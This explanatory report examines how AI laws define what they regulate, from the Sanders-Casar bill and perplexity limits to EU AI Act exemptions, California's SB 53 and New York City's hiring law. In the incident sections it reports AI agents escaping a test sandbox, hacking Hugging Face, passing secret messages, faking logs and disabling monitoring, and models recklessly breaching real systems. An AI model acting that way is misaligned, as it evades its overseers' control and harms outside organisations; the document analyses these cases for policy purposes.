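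A broad reading is harder to reconcile with the rest of what the sponsors want. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and welcomed its potential for medical breakthroughs. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes an agency that would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could keep a model after fixing it. If the most advanced models already have a forbidden trait, they would be permanently illegal, and the temporary pause and the charters would have little left to regulate. The sponsors could solve this by setting a level for each trait and saying how officials should test for it.

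Other critics object more to the ban's permanence than to its definitions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called for a federal AI agency since 2023 and is open to a pause of several years. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nevertheless opposes the bill because he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Mistakes of definition do less harm in a temporary measure, because any over-inclusion ends when the measure expires.

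### What counts as AI doing AI research

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, singles out AI research as an especially consequential field for AI to speed up, because capable systems could then help build more capable ones, a process often called recursive self-improvement. Casar wants a narrower bill aimed at it in the next Congress, but Schlangen notes that the current bill uses the term only once and never defines it.

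A definition would have to specify what counts as research, a question that took statisticians decades to settle. In a hypothetical example, an AI company has a week of technical work that would take people 1,000 hours, and AI does part of each task.

| Work | Hours | Share done by AI | Hours done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building ordinary software with existing tools | 400 | 90% | 360 |
| Preparing data for experiments | 200 | 80% | 160 |
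| Designing and running experiments | 250 | 30% | 75 |
| Choosing questions and interpreting results | 150 | 10% | 15 |

AI does 61% of all the technical work. If the law used the Frascati Manual's definition of R&D, it would exclude the ordinary software but keep the data preparation, because that directly serves a research project, and the AI share would fall to 42% (250 of 600 hours). The share would be 23% if the law counted only the last two rows, and 10% if it counted only choosing questions and interpreting results. A company could truthfully report any of these figures, so a law that banned systems doing "half of AI research" would cover its model only under the first definition, which counts all technical work.

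Anthropic published an estimate of this kind in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. "Led" is stricter than "helped with", so the 26% figure doesn't necessarily mean that Claude had little influence on the rest. Whether Claude's work meets the bill's first trait depends on whether "automated" can describe work that a person supervises, as it does when factory owners use the word.

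Another approach is to measure how much research has sped up. Reason cites a November 2026 assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

The two estimates suggest effects of different sizes. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). METR's estimate implies that AI added more than 50% to the earlier pace, since the pace doubled and AI accounted for most of the increase. Both could be right, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and Anthropic can run experiments it would never have had the staff for.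 And METR measured how much the resulting models improved, which need not match how much time researchers save.

A measure of speed is closer to what the sponsors fear than a share of working hours, because a company could automate most of its routine programming without making much faster progress. But the trend becomes clear only after several models have come out, and METR still has to separate the effect of AI from that of more chips and staff. The share of work is available sooner, but only the company has the records, and Anthropic used its own models to do the grading. Schlangen concedes that people could debate whether a doubling is "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the bill has no such qualifier for "automate".

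### Perplexity as a measure of capability

The leading AI companies are also discussing limits among themselves. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026) reports that they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. That yardstick came from their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

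To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text one token at a time and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

Suppose two models read a medical note that begins with "The" and continues with "patient has a fever". Each word is one token, and the probabilities are invented.

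| Next word | Probability from the weaker model | Probability from the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| patient | 12.5% | 25% |
| has | 50% | 80% |
| a | 50% | 62.5% |
| fever | 12.5% | 50% |
| All four multiplied together | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |

On average, the weaker model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, and the stronger model as if it were choosing between two. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1.

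Using perplexity as the trigger avoids one of the main problems with using compute. If a better algorithm lets a developer get the same predictions from a tenth of the computation, training compute falls by 90% but perplexity stays the same. The developer can also measure perplexity repeatedly during training and stop if the model nears a limit. It can forecast perplexity fairly well from smaller training runs, which it can't do for most specific abilities.

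An agreement would have to specify the details of the test. If the weaker model treated "patient has" and "a fever" as single tokens and still gave the whole phrase a probability of 1/256, its perplexity would be 16 (the square root of 256) instead of 4. Testers can avoid this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. They also need texts that the model hasn't seen in training, since a model can predict a memorised text almost perfectly.

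Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push developers toward more reinforcement learning. Kaplan led the 2020 study that established how predictably language models improve with more compute at predicting text, the task perplexity measures, so he has no obvious reason to underrate it.

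DeepSeek's work supports the first objection. In January 2025 the company reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised a pre-trained model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. A limit on the pre-trained model's perplexity would not have detected this gain. Measuring perplexity again afterwards wouldn't necessarily help, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than the prediction of ordinary text, and can even make a model worse at predicting it. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, which is the shift that Kaplan predicts.

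OpenAI's suggestion is still useful for the stage of training that perplexity describes, and a second test, of what the finished model can do, would cover some of the rest. But perplexity has no natural point that corresponds to human ability. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked people to predict the next token of ordinary web text. The people did worse than even small language models of the time. By this measure, AI passed human level years ago, before it could reliably do long multiplication. Developers that want to limit how far AI exceeds people would need another way to match perplexity to levels of ability.

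## Exemptions for research and the treatment of internal use

A developer can have few duties for a model that exceeds every threshold in a law if it uses the model only for research or only in-house. Most leading models are used only in these ways for some time. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and cites a 2026 METR estimate that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

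Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that in-house use can be riskier than public release. Employees often work with versions of a model that comply with any request, and they may let the model change the company's code or start training runs. Customers and outside researchers can't notice problems because they never see the model.

### The two research exemptions in the AI Act

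Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on any system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service, but not tests in real-world conditions.

"Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to a customer or for the provider's own use in the Union. The second definition refers only to systems, not models, and this omission causes most of the difficulty with in-house use.

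Suppose an American company with an office in Dublin finishes training a language model in January, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP. For the next eight months its staff in both countries use the model to write code and run experiments. The company doesn't sell the model or any product that contains it.

| What the staff use the model for | R&D under the Frascati Manual? | "Scientific" research, on Pistillo's reading of the AI Act? |
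|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the billing software | No | No |
| Inventing a way to get more work out of the company's chips | Yes | No, it is product-oriented |
| Developing a new training method for the next commercial model | Yes | No, it is product-oriented |
| Finding out how a small experimental model stores facts | Yes | Yes |

A statistician would treat the model as a tool, like a microscope, and apply the Frascati criteria to the work done with it. If 60% of that work is R&D, the company reports only that 60%. Article 2(6) doesn't allow such a division. Research has to be the model's only purpose, so the billing software is enough to disqualify the model from the exemption. The company would also struggle to show that it had developed a general language model specifically for research.

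The middle rows of the table depend on what "scientific" means, which the Act doesn't define. One of its recitals contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, and Pistillo uses REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, to distinguish the two. Under REACH, research is scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while trials in a pilot plant are product-oriented. By analogy, Pistillo considers it scientific to train a deliberately faulty model to study the fault, and product-oriented to improve the use of chips.

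The analogy separates research from work on new products, roughly as Novick wanted the statisticians to do in 1965. But Pistillo himself points out its weaknesses. The Large Hadron Collider is not a small laboratory experiment, and a discovery about how models learn may end up in a product whatever the researchers intended. Scientific research also has a broad meaning in the EU's data protection law, which includes technological development and privately funded work. If a court followed that law instead of REACH, a company that trained a model only to do AI research would have a much better claim to the exemption. The company in Dublin would still not qualify, because of its billing software.

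Article 2(8) helps the company for a shorter time. It covers work engineers do on a model before its first use, such as training and benchmarking, but not work they do with it afterwards. In practice the two overlap. Anthropic reported giving its staff several unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation". An engineer who used one of those versions to fix a program was also testing it, and the Act doesn't specify whether that counts as testing or use.

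### Whether in-house use places a model on the market

Even without an exemption, the company may have no safety duties. Its coding assistant is an AI system, but writing code isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the rules for systems require very little. The main safety duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 2 applies the Act to providers who place such models on the market, but doesn't mention providers who put them into service.

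The company can argue that it hasn't placed anything on a market, since it has nothing for sale. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under Recital 97, the duties for models shouldn't apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

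The same recital also contains the best arguments against the company. It treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the provider's own use. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so the exception for internal processes doesn't help a company whose model is far above 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also adds a condition to that exception about the type of model. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's 2025 guidelines list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

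Pistillo also argues that if in-house use of general-purpose models didn't count, the Act would apply to in-house systems built on weak, specialised models but not to those built on the most capable ones.

These arguments suggest that a model of this size is probably covered. But most of them rest on a recital, and the EU's Court of Justice allows a recital to clarify an article, not to override it. A broad reading of "placing on the market" would also remove most of the difference between that term and "putting into service". Pistillo calls the question open, and no court appears to have answered it.

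The result also depends on the Dublin office. If only the staff in California had access to the model, nobody would be using it in the Union. Article 2 does cover foreign systems whose output people use in the Union, for example if the Dublin staff receive research results that the model produced in California. That provision again mentions systems and not models, so it wouldn't impose the duties for systemic risk.

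The position is clearer for a model that the company intends to release. Providers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models to show how they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so. Signatories agree to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. It also requires signatories to report on each model and describe any use of it in developing other models.

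However, Kwon and Casper point out that this detailed report is due only when the model goes on the market. During the eight months of in-house use, the Commission's main document would be the company's general safety framework. The provider also decides which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment, although an in-house model may change every week.

### What California requires for internal use

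California's legislators avoided the European problem by mentioning internal use explicitly, and their statute makes no exception for research. The archived copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The company in the example hasn't deployed its model, so it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on the model. But if its revenue makes it a large frontier developer, its published safety framework has to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It also has to send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing.

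| Stage of the model's life | Duties for systemic risk under the AI Act | Duties of a large developer under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and benchmark tests | Disputed for a model that may never be released | Safety framework |
| In-house use in California only | Probably none | Safety framework and summaries of risk from internal use |
| In-house use in California and Dublin | Probably yes | The same |
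| Sale to customers in both places | Yes | The same, plus a transparency report |

SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act on internal use, but it requires less. A developer has to review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper note that the statute doesn't define "extensively". A company with 5,000 employees could decide that use by 50 of them isn't extensive, even if those 50 run its AI research. The state receives summaries without the underlying test results, and it can't independently verify the summaries.

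### Which incidents developers have to report

Officials who can't observe a model inside the company that develops it depend on that company to tell them when something goes wrong. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident" and requires a developer to report any of them within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

| Critical safety incident | What else has to be true |
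|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's parameters without authorisation | It results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| The developer loses control of a model | It causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | It shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" |

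The AI Act's term is "serious incident". The EU AI Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* gives the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
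- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident has no minimum number of victims or amount of damage, and no exclusion for evaluations. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), the reporting duty in Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, while a separate provision requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. Only the second duty applies so far, since the high-risk rules haven't taken effect.

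The two definitions differ most for incidents in which nobody is hurt. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $200 million of factory equipment without injuring anyone, the damage would count as serious harm to property under the EU definition. In California, the damage would fall well below the billion-dollar threshold, and the loss of control wouldn't count without an injury. A model that deceived its developer and switched off its monitoring could be reportable in California before any harm occurred, but the EU definition would cover it only if the deception led to one of the listed results.

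### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the safety filters that normally block hacking turned off. AI agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently looking for information about the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, said the hack "did not meet the threshold".

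This is clearly right for three of the four kinds of incident, because nobody was injured and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind, deception, is harder to dismiss because, according to Mission Local's account of METR's investigation, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. METR published those findings in late August, after Snow had spoken.

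KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to the deception clause, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking. KQED also describes an earlier test in which a researcher asked a version of Anthropic's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system. If the model had tricked Anthropic's monitoring to do so, the exclusion would have been much more relevant, because the researcher had asked for an escape.

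The state could still conclude that the faked logs didn't show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the agents were seeking information about a test, which is far less serious than causing 50 deaths. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and a model evading its developer's control, so the hack was closer to being reportable than Snow's answer suggests. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to require a report every time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem.

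Under the EU definition, the hack would count if it exposed Europeans' personal data in breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken any customer data. The Code of Practice is stricter than the definition because signatories also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days.

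OpenAI could reply that Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, at least for the unreleased model that took part. The exception for real-world tests doesn't clearly defeat that reply, because it concerns tests that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and these agents got out by accident. The commitment to manage risks before release supports the opposite conclusion. The AI Act has no specific rule for agents that escape during a test.

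### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), it explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

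None of the four seems to be a critical safety incident. Nobody was injured, and the deception clause doesn't apply without concealment, whatever the purpose of the tests. The result under the EU definition again depends on the harm to the outside companies and their data. The Code of Practice would require a report if the breaches were serious.

California's definition therefore treats an honest but reckless model more leniently than a deceptive one. That is defensible, because a developer can correct a fault more easily if the model doesn't hide it. But whether the models hid anything from Anthropic makes little difference to the companies whose systems they entered, and the state has as much reason to want to know about the break-in either way.

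### Whether the definition should be wider

One of legislators' stated reasons for SB 53 was to get early warning of dangerous capabilities. A definition that mostly requires injury or catastrophe serves that purpose poorly, because officials learn of a danger only after it has hurt someone. Deleting "causing death or bodily injury" from the clause on loss of control would extend it to the Hugging Face hack, but also to every case in which an agent deletes the wrong file. A narrower change would add any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. That would cover the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents without making every malfunction reportable.

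State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the statute's annual review of definitions doesn't include "critical safety incident", so legislators would have to change that definition themselves. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now supports a stricter law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

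### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two main claims. Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that it deceived the public with its promises about safety. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security.

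Neither claim depends on whether the hack was a critical safety incident or whether OpenAI had deployed the models. Public nuisance is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and a judge can apply it to an evaluation, in-house use or a released product. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents weren't in an evaluation, so the exclusion in SB 53 wouldn't apply to them. Their conduct might fall under the deception clause if they misled OpenAI and the risk was great enough.

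OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the hack. That defence shows a disadvantage of relying on general law. Bonta could use what OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily, while a developer that did not disclose a similar incident, as SB 53 would often allow, might never face a suit. The deception claim also depends on what a company has promised, so a developer that had promised less about safety would be less exposed to it.

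## Who decides whether a system is covered

Many AI laws let the companies and public bodies they regulate decide first whether a definition applies to them, an arrangement called self-classification. An official may or may not check the decision later. Under SB 53, for example, a developer must first judge whether an incident is serious enough to report, and if it decides the incident is not, state officials may never hear of it.

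Surveys of R&D and innovation also rely on respondents to classify themselves, but a firm that wrongly reports doing no research gains little beyond having a shorter form to fill in. If a company wrongly decides a law doesn't cover its system, it avoids the whole cost of complying. It also files nothing, so officials have little to check.

| | Who decides first | On what evidence | Who checks a "no" |
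|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | The employer | How much weight it gives a tool's output | The city, mainly after complaints |
| California's inventory of government systems | The state agency | Its own reading of the legal definition | Nobody routinely |
| High-risk rules in the EU's AI Act | The provider | The system's intended purpose | National authorities, if they ask |

### New York City's hiring law

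New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must commission an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, publish it and tell applicants about the tool. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined this phrase narrowly, so a tool is covered only if its score or ranking is the sole factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules conclusions reached in other ways.

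Suppose two employers buy the same scoring tool and never let its score overrule a person's conclusion.

| | Weight of the tool's score | Weight of the interview | Weight of references | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 40% | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| Second employer | 40% | 45% | 15% | No |

Any bias in the score affects applicants to both employers about equally, but only the first employer has to commission an audit. Each employer sets its own weights, and applicants can't see them.

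Jacob Metcalf of the research group Data & Society said that the law gives employers "almost unlimited discretion" over whether it applies to them, according to NYSSCPA, a society of accountants. NYSSCPA also quotes Ben Fichter, whose firm audits hiring tools, as saying that many employers argue the law doesn't cover their tool because it doesn't entirely replace human judgement. That argument is wrong because the law also covers tools that substantially assist human judgement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) makes the same mistake when it describes the audit duty as applying to employers that "depend solely on AI" for screening.

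### Looking for audits at 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024), by researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports, reports the first large test of the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and e-mailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

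Of the 391 employers, 18 (5%) had published an audit and 13 (3%) had published a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The researchers couldn't tell what a missing audit meant, a condition they call "null compliance". They list seven possible situations, which fall into four groups.

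| Explanation | Situations that fit it |
|---|---|
| No covered system | The employer doesn't use such a tool |
| Narrow reading | It uses a tool but has decided that the law doesn't apply |
| Non-compliance | It doesn't know about the law, hasn't found an auditor yet, or has an audit and keeps it private |
| Compliance that the students missed | It sends notices by e-mail or post, or published its documents somewhere obscure |

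There is some evidence for each of the first three. One employer told the researchers that it used these tools elsewhere but had decided not to use them for jobs in New York City. It therefore had no covered system, and the law had changed its behaviour.

Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The replies don't show which employers had no tool and which read the law narrowly. Some companies stated on their websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but the law can still cover them. Another published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered, so some employers comply even when they think they don't have to.

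The evidence of non-compliance comes from the audits' results. An auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but in a companion study, people who work in auditing said that many, if not most, tools on the market would fall below that threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit.

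Those clients had accepted that the law applied to them and broke it anyway, and nobody knows how many there are. They had a motive, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination case more expensive than the fine, which the researchers put at a maximum of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

Published audits remained rare. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 public reports by early November 2024, covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

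### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that he called enforcement "ineffective". The city had examined 32 companies and found one problem. DiNapoli's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 cases of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*.

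The law and the companies were the same in both reviews, so the difference came from who did the checking and how. This is stronger evidence of non-compliance than the researchers had in 2023, but it isn't proof, because some of the 17 might be able to show that their tools fall outside the law. The 32 companies also don't give a reliable rate of non-compliance for the whole city.

The city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to DiNapoli's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants are least likely to complain about these employers, because they can't complain about a tool they don't know about. The city agreed to most of the recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and would benefit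 from stricter enforcement.

### California's empty inventory

Private employers have a financial reason to decide that a law doesn't cover them. Public agencies have much less financial reason to do so, but California's agencies made similar mistakes. A 2023 law requires the state's technology department to list every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies use or plan to use. The definition covers any system that assists or replaces human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as decisions about education, employment or criminal justice. Unlike New York City's law, it doesn't require the assistance to be substantial.

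The California Department of Technology surveyed 204 agencies for its first inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). Of the 198 that replied, none reported a high-risk system.

The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists eight systems at four agencies. Six are in use, one is in development, and one was a discontinued trial.

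| Agency | System in use | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Prisons and parole | COMPAS | Scores prisoners' needs to help plan their rehabilitation |
| Prisons and parole | California Static Risk Assessment | Predicts the likelihood of a felony arrest within three years of release |
| Prisons and parole | Parole violation tracking system | Recommends sanctions and whether to end parole |
| California State University | Proctorio | Flags possible cheating in online exams |
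| California State University | Turnitin | Estimates whether AI wrote an essay |
| Unemployment benefits | Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Flags claims for further checks |

KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) notes that some of these systems were missing from the previous year's report. The state can't plausibly claim it had no covered systems then. State regulations require the prison department to use COMPAS and the risk assessment, and prisoners with the highest risk score can't join certain programmes that prepare people for release. California's Legislative Analyst had also reported that the benefits agency stopped payments on 1.1 million claims around the start of 2021 after Thomson Reuters screened them, and that more than half of those claims were legitimate.

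The most likely explanation for most of the missing systems is a narrow reading of the law. Prison staff can override a COMPAS recommendation, so an official might have concluded that staff make the decisions, not the software. That conclusion would be hard to defend because the law uses the word "assist". But the department doesn't explain why the answers changed, and an official might have filled in the form carelessly. The six bodies that didn't reply, including two California State University campuses, were the clearest cases of non-compliance.

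For the second inventory, the department interviewed agencies that had reported a system. Six agencies then withdrew seven systems, with the department's agreement. Most of the withdrawals look correct, such as that of a camera system whose automated features were switched off. But the state transport agency wrote that one of its tools did not "substantially assist" human decisions, although California's definition doesn't include the word "substantially". The error didn't change the outcome for this tool, which supports general traffic research, but the same reading could have removed COMPAS from the inventory.

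The department doesn't mention interviewing any of the roughly 165 agencies that reported nothing. Those agencies could add a system later if they noticed a mistake, but the department's own follow-up was much better at finding systems that didn't belong in the inventory than ones missing from it.

Some omissions result from the law itself rather than from how agencies classify themselves. LAist notes that the law exempts the courts and the University of California. LAist also reports that the inventory omits California State University's contract for a version of ChatGPT. Whether the contract belongs there depends on how staff use ChatGPT. A lecturer who grades essays with it is probably making a decision about a student, but one who plans a class with it isn't.

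*State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reports that New York State agencies were unsure whether tools they already had qualified for oversight. New York City still relies on its agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

### High-risk classification in the AI Act

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two routes to high-risk status. Under Article 6(1), an AI system that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product, is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Article 6(2) covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III.

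Article 6(3) contains an exception to the second route. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider decides whether its system qualifies. "Significant risk" is as open to interpretation as "substantially assist", but the legislators limited the exception to four kinds of task and excluded any system that profiles people, which means evaluating personal characteristics such as reliability or performance at work.

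| Recruitment tool | Can its provider claim the exception? | Does New York City's law cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Puts CVs into a standard format | Probably, as a narrow procedural task | No |
| Improves the wording of a recruiter's finished report | Probably, as an improvement to completed human work | No |
| Flags decisions that depart from a recruiter's usual pattern | Probably, if a person reviews them | Probably not |
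| Translates applications before a recruiter reads them | Probably, as a preparatory task | No |
| Scores applicants on their likely performance | No, because it profiles them | Only if the employer gives the score enough weight |

The last row shows the main advantage of the European approach. A scoring tool has the same status for every customer, and its provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that recruiters also hold interviews.

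A provider that claims the exception has to document its assessment before sale, hand it over if national authorities ask, and enter the system in a public EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The European Commission published practical examples of classification in May 2026, in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

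A provider has to register only if it accepts that its system is an AI system with a listed use. A bank that believes its credit-scoring regression isn't AI doesn't have to claim an exception, so it leaves no entry in the database. The database therefore lists the more cautious providers but not those that read the definition of an AI system most narrowly.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union presented its 2026 amendment as a simplification. Some provisions change which systems count as high-risk, while others only change when the rules start to apply.

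| Subject | What the amendment did |
|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system, list of sensitive uses, Article 6(3) exception | Left them unchanged |
| "Safety component" | Limited "safety function" to components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property |
| Products that need an outside assessment only for other reasons, such as radio interference | Removed them from the route to high-risk status |
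| Machinery | Moved the detailed requirements to the EU's machinery law |
| Database entries for claimed exceptions | Deleted the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is sold |
| High-risk duties | Delayed them to December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for products |

The legislators narrowed the definition of "safety component" because they thought the old one was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. A system that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as one. For example, software that sends lifts to different floors to shorten waiting times would normally be outside the definition. It would still be a safety component if a malfunction could endanger passengers, such as by moving a lift with its doors open. This limits the narrowing, but a provider has to judge what a malfunction could do.

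Machinery with AI is not exempt from regulation either. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, and they must apply by August 2028. Whether they will be equally strict depends on rules the Commission has yet to adopt.

The change to the database weakens a check on self-classification. The Commission had proposed abolishing registration for claimed exceptions, but the legislators kept it as "crucial" for surveillance and public accountability. However, a researcher who looks up a recruitment tool will see only which of the four conditions its provider relies on, while national authorities can still request the full reasoning.

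The delay also gives companies more time to qualify for the exemption for private systems already on the market. The legislators explain that lawfully selling one copy before the duties start exempts later copies of the same design. Because Article 6 doesn't apply yet, nobody can know how many providers will claim the exception.

### The case for self-classification

*Null Compliance* acknowledges that leaving the first decision to the regulated party is common practice. Having officials make it instead would take a lot of staff time. Suppose companies offer 10,000 AI systems with potentially sensitive uses, and an official needs three days to classify each one. The work would take 30,000 working days, or a year's work for about 136 officials at 220 days each. Companies would also have to wait for a decision before selling harmless products, and many would need another decision after a major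 update.

Providers also know more about their systems than officials do. An official would have to ask the provider what a system is for and how it works, then rely largely on the answer. An honest provider can usually classify its own system faster and more accurately than an official can.

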